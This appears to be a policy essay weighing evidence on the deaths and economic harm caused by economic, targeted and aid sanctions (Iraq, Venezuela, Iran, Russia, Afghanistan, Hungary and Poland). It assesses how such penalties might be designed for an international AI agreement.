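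In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 survey. Researchers who surveyed mothers after Saddam fell about births in the same years did not find the huge rise in child mortality. According to figures quoted in a debate on the website ZNetwork, the 2006 survey put mortality at 49 per 1,000 for roughly 1992 to 1996 and 41 for the five years before the survey.

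Demographers had disagreed about the death toll well before that. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi children in 2000, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 excess deaths for 1991–98, which relied on the 1999 survey, and another of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96.

Even a flat child death rate in Iraq could mean extra deaths, because child mortality was falling in most countries at the time. One participant in the ZNetwork debate compares Iraq with Saudi Arabia, where the rate fell from 44 per 1,000 in 1991 to 26 in 1998, and concludes that the war and the embargo together killed more than 100,000 Iraqi children. The arithmetic is plausible, since Iraq had about 700,000 births a year and a gap of 10 to 15 deaths per 1,000 births means 7,000 to 10,500 deaths a year, or roughly 84,000 to 126,000 over twelve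 years. But Iraq, unlike Saudi Arabia, had fought Iran for eight years and lost a war to a coalition, so some of the gap would have opened without any embargo.

Other harm is better documented, although many of the figures come from the Iraqi government or from campaigners. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a 2003 analysis by the Iraqi health ministry, which found that health funding fell by 90% during the 1990s. It also describes widespread malnutrition, shortages of medical supplies and disease spread by dirty water. The embargo was only partly to blame, because output per person had already fallen by 57% between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran.

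### How an embargo reaches a hospital

Sanctions do most of their damage by reducing a country's income. A government that depends on oil exports loses revenue when other states stop buying, and cuts spending on clinics, water treatment and salaries. The country also earns fewer dollars, so its currency falls and imports cost more. Nearly all sanctions exempt medicine, so they seldom stop it at the border, but if the currency loses three quarters of its value, an imported drug costs four times as much in local money, while wages may not rise at all.

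In Iraq both effects were extreme. The Transnational Institute, an advocacy organisation, reports that by 1995 food prices had risen by 4,500% and the average monthly income was worth two dollars. Surgeons were performing less than a third as many operations as before the war, and by 1998 over half of the medical equipment did not work. When water pumps also fail, diarrhoea spreads, which is most dangerous to small children.

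In richer countries the harm is less visible. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a 2024 review of 59 studies, found that Iranians with multiple sclerosis paid more out of pocket for treatment, and some families faced ruinous bills. Hospitals may also be unable to buy drugs that sanctions allow, because banks refuse the payment. *The experiences and perceptions of people with chronic and rare diseases*, a study of Iranian patients, cites a 30% rise in hospital deaths in the former Yugoslavia under sanctions, but war had also damaged that region.

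### The 2025 estimate of 564,258 deaths a year

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), writing in The Lancet Global Health, tried to measure these effects across 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They used records of US, EU and UN sanctions, and classed sanctions as unilateral if the US or the EU imposed them without a UN programme against the same country. They tested whether death rates in seven age groups were higher in years under sanctions, allowing for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends, income, schooling, democracy and war.

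A correlation of this kind cannot show what caused what, so they added four methods:

- Entropy balancing gives more weight to unsanctioned cases that resemble the sanctioned ones on measured traits.
- An event study compares death rates in the years before sanctions began with those in the years after.
- Granger tests check whether sanctions come before the change in deaths or after it.
- Instrumental variables look for something that makes sanctions more likely but has no other effect on deaths. They used the distance between a country's voting record in the UN General Assembly and those of the US and the EU, on the reasoning that governments rarely sanction their friends.

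In the main results, sanctions raised the death rate of children under five by 8.4 log points, or nearly 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 13.0 log points. The death rate of people aged 60 to 80 rose by 2.4 log points. Under economic sanctions, the increase in infant mortality grew from 5.9 log points in the first three years to 8.3 in the next three and 10.0 after that. There was no measurable difference before sanctions began.

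From these rates, Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a 95% interval of 367,838 to 760,677. They compare this with about 106,000 battle deaths a year, and with estimates of around half a million war deaths when civilians are included. Children under five made up 51% of the deaths they attribute to sanctions since 1970.

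By contrast, none of the 14 estimates for UN sanctions differed significantly from zero, and six were negative. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the UN may design its sanctions more carefully because more governments scrutinise them, but warn that their data cannot rule out a large effect of UN sanctions. When they put American and European unilateral sanctions into the same calculation, only the American ones had a significant effect.

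The total of 564,258 deaths is only 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, which had nearly 16 million deaths a year, more than a quarter of the world's total. The main calculation records only whether a country was under sanctions of a given type, so it assigns the same proportional harm to a country under a near-total embargo and to one under mild financial limits. The world total may therefore be roughly right while the figure for any single country is badly wrong.

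The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that has long criticised US sanctions, funded the work. Rodríguez discloses that he owns a consultancy on Venezuela and serves as an expert witness in litigation involving the country.

### When a crisis causes both the sanctions and the deaths

Governments usually impose sanctions after a coup, a war or a wave of repression, all of which can themselves kill people. If a coup wrecks the health service and brings sanctions in the same year, both an event study and a Granger test will find that deaths rise just after sanctions begin, but neither method can separate the effects of two causes that start together.

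The voting records could separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises behind them, but only if a country's foreign policy has no other connection with its death rate. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that governments that vote against Washington may also run their economies badly, but report that most of their results hold when they control for trade and economic policy. They also found that non-economic sanctions, such as arms embargoes and travel bans, were associated with higher mortality in four of the seven age groups. A travel ban on a minister is unlikely to raise mortality, so some of that association probably comes from the crisis behind the ban. Controlling for income creates a bias in the other direction, because it excludes some of the deaths that sanctions cause by making people poorer.

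A 2021 study by Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier found that UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average, and American sanctions by less. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) point out in a published letter, *Beyond national resilience*, that this is the reverse of the 2025 ranking, and they call for a direct comparison. The results may differ because the embargoes on Iraq, Haiti and Yugoslavia weigh more heavily in Gutmann's data, which end in 2012.

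Iran is another awkward case. It has been under some of the longest and heaviest sanctions anywhere, yet Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, finds no clear break in its life expectancy when sanctions changed. He draws on *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran*, in which the one dramatic shock is Covid-19, the leading cause of death in 2020 and 2021. He also cites a 20-year study of 28 indicators, which found no stable effect on many major mortality outcomes but recurring problems with medicine prices, medicine supply and interrupted treatment.

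This counts against Gutmann's estimate more than against the 2025 one. A loss of 1.2 years should be visible in a national trend, but a 3.6% rise in all death rates would lower life expectancy in a country like Iran by only four or five months, which a long-term improvement could easily mask. The evidence also doesn't rule out the claim by Stanford researchers, in Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war*, that the sanctions before 2015 shattered Iran's health system.

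### The dispute over Venezuela

Rodríguez argued in *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts* (2023) that single-country studies can usefully supplement worldwide comparisons but have pitfalls of their own. His debate with three other Venezuela specialists illustrates both points.

In August 2017 the United States barred Venezuela's government and state oil company from new borrowing in American markets, and in January 2019 it began blocking most of Venezuela's oil trade with the US. The country's economic output fell by nearly three quarters between 2013 and 2020, and more than eight million people eventually left. In 2019 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Mark Weisbrot (a co-author of the 2025 study) blamed the 2017 measures for 40,000 deaths. They reached that number by assuming that sanctions had caused the entire rise in mortality from 2017 to 2018. Sachs later said he did not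 want anyone to think the figures were precise.

Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026), in *From Collective Punishment to Constraints on Authority*, argue that most of Venezuela's collapse came before the sanctions. By 2017, imports had fallen by 77% and the undernourished share of the population had risen from 2.5% to 23.5%. They calculate that 52% of the output lost between 2013 and 2023 had already been lost by then. They add that other shocks happened at about the same time as the sanctions. The government stripped the elected parliament of its powers and put a general in charge of the oil company, and in March 2019 blackouts left most of the country without electricity for nearly a week.

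Rodríguez (2026) objects in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* that Santos and colleagues count 2017 as a year before sanctions. If 2017 counts as a sanctions year, the share of the loss that came before sanctions drops from 52% to 36%.

| Year | Change in Venezuela's output |
|---|---|
| 2013 | +1.3% |
| 2014 | −3.9% |
| 2015 | −6.2% |
| 2016 | −17.0% |
| 2017 (sanctions from August) | −15.7% |
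| 2018 | −19.7% |
| 2019 (oil sanctions from January) | −27.7% |
| 2020 | −30.0% |

Venezuela's economy shrank by an average of 6.7% a year in the first four years and 23.5% a year in the last four. That comparison makes Rodríguez's case look stronger than it is, because the economy was already shrinking by 17% in the last full year before sanctions, and the pandemic hit in 2020. His argument about oil prices is stronger. If the price halves before sanctions and then fully recovers while sanctions cut production by three quarters, export income falls by half in each period. The rate of decline stays the same even though sanctions explain all of the second fall. Venezuela's oil price did rise from 36 dollars a barrel in 2017 to 79 in 2022, which should have helped the economy.

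The critics then looked within the country, reasoning that if sanctions did their damage through the oil industry, oil-producing municipalities should have suffered most. Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles (2026), in *Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions*, compared 38 oil municipalities with the other 297 on cornflour sales, migration to Colombia, election turnout and night-time lights in satellite images. The oil municipalities did no worse. Rodríguez replies that sanctions work mainly by leaving the whole country short of dollars, which can hurt a town without oil just as much. If he is right, the comparison could show no difference even if sanctions did great harm.

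Rodríguez (2026) argues in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* that the critics' projections for Venezuela without sanctions imply that output would have fallen by 98%, to 107 dollars per person, which is 40% of the level in the world's poorest country. That is a strong reason to reject the projections, but it does not establish his own estimate that sanctions caused more than half of the collapse. Sanctions very probably deepened Venezuela's crisis, but nobody has yet determined by how much.

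### Cutting aid

Withholding a benefit can also kill people. *The impact of aid sanctions on maternal and child mortality, 1990–2019* (Gibson, Wise and colleagues, 2025) covers 88 episodes in which donors cut development aid to 67 low- and middle-income countries after events such as coups and human rights abuses. These countries lost an average of about $16 million a year in health aid, or 17%.

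| Deaths | Extra deaths a year, per 100,000 births (95% interval) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 129.3 (11.7 to 246.9) | 3.1% |
| Children under five | 47.1 (−2.8 to 97.0) | 3.6% |
| Mothers | 10.9 (2.2 to 19.6) | 6.4% |

The typical sanctions episode lasted five years. Gibson and colleagues calculate that an episode of that length would wipe out about 64% of the average improvement in maternal mortality since 1990, and more than a quarter of the improvement in mortality among infants and young children. Among the longer episodes, the clear rise in deaths came in the fourth and fifth years. After the 2009 coup in Madagascar, donors suspended all non-humanitarian aid until the 2014 elections, and Unicef estimated that the health budget fell by 40% in the first year.

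The intervals are wide, and the one for children under five includes zero. Coups also disrupt clinics directly, and Gibson and colleagues cannot fully exclude small differences between the groups before the cuts. The case for harm is still fairly strong here, because donors paid for an average of 28.5% of health spending in poor countries in 2019. The paper's discussion of Iraq is less careful and repeats the figure of 500,000 dead children.

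For an AI agreement, these deaths are a reason to suspend votes and committee seats before anything that clinics depend on.

### How often governments give way

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from Hufbauer, Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and called a result of 9 or more a success. The 1990 edition of their study found 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or about 35%. The 2007 edition, with 204 cases, found 34%.

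In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reexamined the 40 successes and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. By his count, force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the other cases, and in eight the target had never made the concession. Six were trade disputes or similar cases that he did not consider economic sanctions, and three were unclear. That leaves a success rate of about 4% across all the cases studied.

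Haiti shows why the counts differ. Soldiers overthrew its elected president in 1991, and foreign governments responded with sanctions that the UN tightened into a near-total embargo. In 1993, soon after an oil embargo began, the generals signed a deal to step down, but they broke the agreement. They gave up power in September 1994, when American troops were about to invade. Gibson and colleagues cite an estimate that 20,000 more Haitian children died than would have otherwise. Hufbauer and his colleagues can give sanctions partial credit for the result, while Pape credits the invasion force. Elliott replied to Pape that sanctions often work together with other pressure, so a test that excludes such cases is too strict. Her standard is more useful for a treaty that also threatens force, like the MIRI drafts, while Pape's is better for anyone who hopes that sanctions will make force unnecessary.

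Newer data have not settled the argument. According to Santos and colleagues, the Global Sanctions Database gives a full or partial success rate of 35% for 2000 to 2016, and above 80% for sanctions meant to promote democracy. Hufbauer and colleagues found that only about three in ten attempts to change a regime or bring democracy succeeded. The database relies largely on official statements and press reports about whether a goal was met, which do not show that sanctions were the reason. All of these counts also include both embargoes and much milder measures, so none is a success rate for broad sanctions alone.

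A different bias makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Governments that most fear sanctions tend to give in when threatened, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves them out. Partly for this reason, other scholars built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions database, which includes threats. Even that database misses violations that governments never attempted because they feared sanctions.

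Whether sanctions succeed also depends on what the sanctioning states demand, as it did in Rhodesia and at Dayton. Hufbauer and his colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in about half of the attempts to win modest policy changes and in roughly three in ten attempts to weaken a country's military.

Neither count captures Iraq's outcome well. The embargo did not get Iraq's army out of Kuwait or remove Saddam from power. But after 2003, American inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years earlier, and that Saddam's overriding aim had been to get sanctions lifted. Sanctions had apparently helped to disarm him without other governments knowing it. A state that had deleted an illegal AI model could likewise have complied without other governments knowing.

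The argument from stakes depends heavily on whether sanctions succeed 4% or 35% of the time. In a country of 50 million people with 350,000 deaths a year, sanctions that raise deaths by 3.6% kill 12,600 people a year, or about 100,000 in eight years. That is roughly 290,000 deaths for each violation stopped at a 35% success rate, and about 2.5 million at 4%. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the embargo would prevent more deaths than it caused if the violation added more than about one in 28,000 to the risk of extinction at the 35% rate, or one in 3,200 at the 4% rate. Both thresholds are likely too low, because a full embargo would probably kill more people than the average sanction behind the 3.6% figure.

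### What would settle the size of the harm

Rodríguez and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers can test the most disputed result. They could replace the yes-or-no record of sanctions with the amount of trade and finance each country lost. If sanctions kill mainly by making countries poorer, deaths should rise with that loss. If countries under travel bans and arms embargoes do nearly as badly as those under trade bans, the underlying crises probably cause many of the deaths.

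Researchers could also compare similar crises in which some countries faced sanctions and others did not. American law restricts aid after a military coup, but the US government has sometimes avoided the restriction by declining to call an event a coup, as it did with Egypt in 2013. Comparing such cases with coups that did lead to aid cuts would help separate the effects of the cuts from those of the coups. If sanctions cause deaths, deaths should also fall faster after sanctions end than in similar countries that never had them. Syria would be hard to use for this test because its war ended at almost the same time as Western governments eased sanctions in 2025.

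Under future sanctions, Majdzadeh wants health agencies to track signs of harm that appear before deaths, such as medicines running out, treatment stopping midway and families paying more for care. The World Health Organization's office for the eastern Mediterranean has commissioned a monitoring tool of this kind. Such records would show harm within months and identify where it begins, but researchers would still have to estimate the resulting deaths.

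Members of an AI agreement would also need figures on deaths that neither side controls. The Iraqi government had a motive to exaggerate child deaths, and the states behind the embargo had a motive to play them down. Members could pay an independent body to survey households before any sanctions begin and at regular intervals afterwards. If the penalised government kept the surveyors out, they could later ask mothers about every birth and death in the family, as researchers did in Iraq after 2003.

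## Whether targeted sanctions work and whom they reach

Targeted sanctions have a poor record of changing the conduct of the people responsible for a violation, though their defenders claim that they work and spare nearly everyone else. How well they spare bystanders depends mostly on whether ordinary people can avoid dealing with the sanctioned person, firm or agency.

### How scholars scored UN sanctions

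Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert led the Targeted Sanctions Consortium and present its main results in *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (2016). They judge each phase, or episode, of a country's sanctions separately and object to a single verdict on the whole. A new episode begins when the Security Council changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions, normally by passing a new resolution. The final data, in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (2018), cover 63 episodes from 23 programmes.

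According to the codebook of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), researchers rated the outcome for each purpose of the sanctions from 1 to 5. When the purpose was coercion, 1 meant that the target ignored the Security Council, 3 that it made significant concessions and 5 that it met all the main demands. They also rated how much the UN sanctions contributed to the outcome, from 0 (they made things worse) to 5 (they mattered more than anything else). If the contribution scored at least 3, an episode counted as effective when the outcome scored 4 or 5 and as mixed when it scored 3.

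A contribution score of 3 means only that sanctions reinforced other measures, which were nearly always present. According to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), diplomacy accompanied 97% of UN sanctions, and threats or use of force accompanied 62%. Sanctions were therefore rarely the only measure at work in an episode rated "effective".

In 2012, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium published early results from 56 episodes. The last column gives the later, lower rates from Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and when do sanctions work?*

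| Purpose | Effective, 2012 | Mixed, 2012 | Ineffective, 2012 | Effective, later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce a change of conduct | 13% | 26% | 62% | 10% |
| Constrain the target | 42% | 15% | 43% | 27% |
| Signal that it broke a norm | 43% | 32% | 25% | 27% |

Coercion has the lowest success rate in both counts, but the rates depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. In 2012 the consortium rated 22 episodes as effective at constraining. If all 22 had kept that rating, the rate in the later count of 63 episodes would be at least 35%. It was 27%, so the researchers must have downgraded some episodes.

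The signalling rate is also less useful than it looks, because an episode scores well if the Council states the norm clearly and the target becomes isolated, whether or not the target changes its behaviour.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk also examine when sanctions work better, drawing partly on a wider database that includes embargoes. Sanctions succeeded almost half the time when trade with the sanctioning states exceeded a tenth of the target's output, compared with a third overall. About 40% of the successes came within the first year. Narrow demands, such as handing over suspects, worked better than vague ones.

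Sanctions also work better when they come as a surprise, because a government that expects them can stockpile goods and find other suppliers. An AI treaty that lists its penalties in advance loses that surprise but makes the threat clearer. This is probably worthwhile, since Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that threats work better than imposed sanctions.

### Are narrower sanctions weaker?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner reviewed the research in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011) and found targeted sanctions somewhat more humane than embargoes but no better at winning concessions, and in many ways worse. He notes that the embargoes on Iraq, Haiti and Yugoslavia each produced at least moderate concessions. Libya was the model success for targeted sanctions, handing over suspects in an airliner bombing and later giving up its weapons programmes. But Libya was also negotiating in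 secret and, after the invasion of Iraq, had reason to fear being invaded itself.

Drezner argues that an embargo can work by causing mass unrest, turning the elite against the leader or bringing down the government. Targeted sanctions depend on the elite alone, and a government can keep them from working by compensating the people sanctioned. Targeted sanctions also cost the states that impose them very little, so those states can leave them in place for years without asking whether they work.

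The comparison is somewhat biased against targeted sanctions. Governments imposed embargoes in the gravest cases and, as Drezner acknowledges, backed all three with military force, which may explain some of the concessions.

Drezner's claim that embargoes can sometimes cause less suffering is harder to dismiss. Some studies he reviews found that embargoes ended civil wars sooner than targeted measures did and won quicker concessions from democracies. A short embargo may do less damage than a long war, but there is no guarantee that an embargo will be short.

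In *How not to sanction*, Drezner (2022) finds that financial sanctions are an exception to the weak record of targeted sanctions. From 2010, the United States and its allies cut Iranian banks off from foreign business and made Iran's oil hard to sell. Iran's oil revenue halved within two years, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections to check them. This success comes closest to what an AI agreement would need. However, restrictions on banks and oil are at the broad end of what the consortium calls targeted, and Drezner concludes that financial sanctions hurt the wider population almost as much as the elite.

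In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran's oil exports fell by more than 80%, its currency lost over 60% of its value, and the price of basic goods nearly doubled in 2019. From May 2019 Iran broke the agreement's nuclear limits one by one. The economic pressure was at least as heavy as before 2015, but the United States now made twelve demands, eight of them unrelated to the nuclear programme. As in Rhodesia, the demands probably affected the outcome about as much as the hardship did.

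### What happened to listed Russian firms

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU sanctioned Russian officials, businessmen and companies. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) measured the damage to the companies. Ahn worked for the US State Department at the time.

They matched the sanctions lists to nearly 600 firms and more than 2,000 subsidiaries, then compared how these firms did before and after the listing with how unlisted firms did in the same country and industry. The price of oil collapsed in the same year, which hurt listed and unlisted oil companies alike. The gap that opened between them is therefore a better estimate of the sanctions' effect than the listed companies' losses alone.

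On average, a listed firm lost about a quarter of its revenue, over half of its asset value and a third of its employees relative to its peers. The damage also spread a little beyond the listed firms. Western rules extend sanctions to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. Companies in which the listed firm held a smaller stake could legally trade, but they did about as badly.

Ahn and Ludema model a sanction as the loss of some foreign inputs. If a firm keeps a share *n* of its inputs, its cost per unit becomes

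c = n^(1/(1−ξ))

times what it was, where ξ measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A firm that loses a fifth of its inputs sees costs rise by about 6% if ξ is 5, but by 25% if ξ is 2. Advanced AI chips have few substitutes, so an AI laboratory would be closer to the second case. Ahn (2022), in *The Sword and the Shield*, a later presentation of the work, reports that Russian firms suffered most in industries that relied on Western services such as finance and technology.

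The model also predicts that a government will protect a firm whose output it badly needs, taking it over if necessary, and so bear the firm's losses itself. Ahn and Ludema tested this with three official lists of firms that Moscow considered vital, 374 in all, 40 of them under sanctions. For those 40, state support offset the whole estimated fall in revenue and about half of the losses in assets and jobs.

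Ahn estimates the direct harm to listed firms at 95 billion dollars and the cost of shielding the vital ones at another 77 billion, for a total of 7.5% of Russia's 2013 output. If the public paid the whole 77 billion through taxes and reduced services, the cost would be about 530 dollars per Russian. A government can therefore spread the cost of a narrow sanction across its population, though Ahn stresses that this is the government's choice. Shielded firms may also take loans that unlisted firms would otherwise have received.

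These totals are probably too high. When customers leave a listed firm for an unlisted rival, the gap between the two firms' sales widens by twice the amount that moved, but the country has lost nothing. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that sanctions could cut Russian output by 1 to 1.5%, and most economists attributed most of the slump to the oil price.

None of this made Russia return Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Since then, bans on goods have constrained it more visibly. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found that Russia's imports of banned products fell by 27% through 2023, even after much of the trade moved to third countries.

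### How a legal medicine fails to arrive

A sanction can widen after governments adopt it. National laws sometimes go further than the UN resolution they implement, and United Nations University describes how banks then widen the measure again. A bank that cannot be sure who benefits from a payment may refuse all business with the country. Bankers call this over-compliance "de-risking".

Refusing a legal payment that involves a sanctioned country is usually a sensible decision for a bank. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost 9 billion dollars for handling payments connected with Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Suppose a bank would earn 5,000 dollars from a payment for cancer drugs. If it sees even a one in a million chance of a fine that size, the expected fine is about 9,000 dollars, which is more than it would earn, so it should refuse. The inequality p × C > G, which describes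 how a penalty deters a government, also describes how the risk of a fine deters a bank from handling a legal payment.

Such refusals have caused medicine shortages in Iran, even though American law exempts medicine from the sanctions. Iran makes most of its own drugs but imports the more specialised ones and many raw ingredients.

1. An Iranian importer orders a drug and needs euros or dollars, which it gets through an Iranian bank.
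2. The United States lists that bank. In October 2018 it listed Parsian Bank, which handled much of the trade in food and medicine. In September 2019 it listed the central bank under counter-terrorism powers, and the medicine exemption did not cover dealings with it until a special licence followed in February 2020.
3. The importer finds another bank, but the foreign bank that would receive the money has to check every party to the sale. Many refuse.
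4. The manufacturer, unsure of being paid, stops shipping.
5. Pharmacies run down their stock, prices rise, and patients ration doses or buy from smugglers.

Some manufacturers stop selling even when they could be paid. The Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped supplying Iran with special dressings for epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic disease that makes skin blister and tear, though no sanction forbade the sale. Children with the disease had to use ordinary bandages, which tear the skin when removed.

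Bank refusals caused only part of the shortage. Drezner cites IMF figures showing that Iran's official reserves fell from 122.5 billion dollars in 2018 to 4 billion in 2020. A country without foreign currency cannot buy medicine even if sanctions clearly exempt it, so better paperwork helps only with the part of the shortage that banks cause.

### Afghanistan's central bank

After the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, kept in New York. Other countries froze roughly $2 billion more. The United States had listed the Taliban as a terrorist group but had never listed the bank.

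Until then, the central bank had supported the currency by selling dollars, which arrived as banknotes on regular flights. The flights stopped, and to prevent a run the authorities limited withdrawals to 200 dollars a week per customer, so employers with money in their accounts could not pay their staff. Foreign banks refused transfers to any Afghan bank, and importers of flour and fuel struggled to pay suppliers. The currency fell from about 80 afghanis to the dollar to more than 120 by December. A sack of flour that cost 20 dollars abroad rose from 1,600 afghanis to 2,400 while many families were losing their wages.

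That winter the UN estimated that nearly 23 million people, over half the population, did not have enough to eat. Besides the freeze, donors had stopped the aid that paid for about three-quarters of public spending, and a drought had ruined harvests. The loss of aid probably did more damage than the freeze, but the freeze made that damage harder to repair because aid groups could not move money into the country.

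American officials had reason to be cautious, because the Taliban had appointed a man under US sanctions to a senior post at Afghanistan's central bank. But ordinary Afghans depended on the bank, and most of the people hurt by the freeze on its assets had done nothing to warrant sanctions.

From September 2021 the US Treasury issued a series of licences, and in February 2022 it allowed nearly all dealings with Afghan state institutions. The UN flew in cash, often 40 million dollars at a time. Half of the money in New York moved to a Swiss fund meant to benefit Afghans. By early 2025 the fund had grown to nearly 4 billion dollars with interest and had paid nothing into Afghanistan.

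### Exemptions, licences and comfort letters

In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian work from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. Aid organisations had previously needed separate exemptions, where any existed. The resolution covers money and goods that UN agencies, the Red Cross and certain other aid groups need to deliver aid or meet basic human needs, even if some of these reach a sanctioned person. An aid group can, for example, pay a road toll to a sanctioned official. India abstained because it feared that terrorist groups would pose as charities.

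The exemption from the sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State was due to expire after two years, but in December 2024 the Council extended it indefinitely.

The resolution has three gaps that matter for penalties under an AI agreement. It applies to asset freezes but not to bans on goods, so aid workers in North Korea still need permission to bring in banned equipment. It protects aid groups but not commercial importers, who handle most of Iran's medicine trade. And it does not bind the United States or the EU when they impose their own sanctions. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) counts 596 active sanctions at the end of 2023, only 6% of them imposed by the UN. Since the resolution passed, the United States, the EU and the UK have added similar exemptions to many of their own programmes.

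A general licence lets anyone carry out a class of transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid, and a specific licence covers one applicant. A comfort letter is a weaker assurance, in which officials tell a bank that they do not intend to penalise a particular deal. Banks still worry that the next administration will disagree, or that they will miss a sanctioned shareholder somewhere in the chain.

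Special payment channels have had little success. In January 2020 a Swiss scheme with American approval sent Iran cancer and transplant drugs worth 2.3 million euros, but few companies used it afterwards. European governments set up a company called INSTEX to trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

There is little evidence on the newer exemptions. Aid groups have welcomed the legal certainty but still report that transfers are refused or delayed. In 2025, Sabatini and Isard still named obstacles to aid among the main concerns about sanctions, and they want governments to develop a way to measure unintended harm. After the UN reimposed sanctions on Iran in September 2025, Stanford researchers warned in Al Jazeera that safeguards for health often collapse, but their evidence came from the sanctions before 2015, so it cannot show whether Resolution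 2664 has helped.

### Which AI listings would spread

Sanctions on a state-owned data centre firm can affect far fewer people than sanctions on a central bank. Nearly every import, salary and savings account in a country depends on the central bank in some way, and the bank has no competitor. A data centre firm that trains models for the state may have only one customer. If the firm holds 10,000 chips worth 300 million dollars and loses half its value, as sanctioned Russian firms did, the government can make up the loss with 150 million dollars, or 1.50 dollars per person in a country of 100 million.

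The penalty is also weak, because a government that expects to gain 100 billion dollars from a secret model will hardly notice a loss of 150 million.

Sanctions are most likely to harm bystanders who cannot easily stop using the listed firm's services. A national cloud company may store hospital records and process card payments as well as train models, and a state telecoms operator carries everyone's calls. Listing a state holding company is risky because of the American and European ownership rule. If the company owns half or more of both an AI laboratory and a port, listing it also blocks the port, so states imposing sanctions should list the laboratory by name instead.

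Vague rules would extend a penalty to more people. Few banks could tell whether a payment for servers was for an illegal training run or a university's weather forecasts, so some would refuse every payment from the country for electronics. Something similar happened with software in 2019, when GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions. It obtained a licence to restore full service in Iran in January 2021.

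When the U.S. Treasury listed Russian technology targets, including some in AI, it said it was protecting citizens' access to telecommunications. An AI agreement could go further by requiring a general licence for hospitals, schools and phone networks on the day of the listing, because the Afghan licences came in stages over six months, while people were already going hungry.

### What would settle the dispute

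The consortium's figures stop in 2013, but the Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* page says they will be updated in 2025–26. The update would be more convincing if two teams scored each episode independently and published their disagreements. Researchers also need to study cases without UN sanctions. In 2008, for example, Russia and China vetoed a travel ban and asset freeze on Zimbabwe's leaders. Cases like this could show what targets do when the Council fails to act, although sanctions by other governments would complicate the comparison.

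Bank records hold the missing evidence on how sanctions affect bystanders. American banks must report payments they stop because sanctions forbid them, but not lawful payments they refuse out of caution. If regulators collected reports of both, researchers could check whether more payments for medicine went through after a licence took effect. If more did and medicine became cheaper, better licences would be worth the effort. If more did but pharmacies stayed empty, the shortage would come from a lack of foreign currency, and the only remedy would be to exempt central banks and major exports from sanctions.

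## What freezing EU funds did in Hungary and Poland

Between 2021 and 2026 the European Union withheld tens of billions of euros from Hungary and Poland, out of a budget that all 27 members share. Their governments had weakened the independence of judges and, in Hungary, the safeguards against corruption. The EU did not restrict their trade. The freeze is the best-documented case of states suspending a benefit as a penalty, which some advocates want in AI agreements.

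The EU turned to freezing funds after another penalty had stalled. Article 7 of its founding treaty lets members suspend a government's voting rights, but only if all the other governments first agree that it has seriously and persistently broken EU values. Hungary and Poland had each promised to block such a finding against the other.

### Three tools

The EU's cohesion funds pay for railways, waterworks, training and similar projects, mostly in poorer regions. Its recovery fund, created during the Covid-19 pandemic, pays governments for completing reforms and investments.

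| Tool | What the government must do | Who decides | Held back from Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget conditionality (Regulation 2020/2092) | Stop rule-of-law failings that endanger EU money | The Council (the member governments), by qualified majority | 6.3 billion euros |
| Enabling conditions of cohesion funds | Respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | The Commission (the EU's executive) | 10.2 billion over judges, and smaller sums over other rights |
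| Milestones of the recovery fund | Complete listed reforms by a deadline | The Commission, under a plan the Council approved | About 10.4 billion |

A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's people, so an accused government needs several allies to block a decision. Poland and Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the regulation, but BusinessNow.mt reports that the court dismissed both challenges.

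The Council can use the regulation against a government that mistreats its judges only if it finds that the mistreatment harms the EU's budget, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". The enabling conditions are broader, and in Hungary the Commission used them to object to the state of the courts, limits on academic freedom, the treatment of asylum seekers and a "child protection" law that restricted content about LGBTQI+ people.

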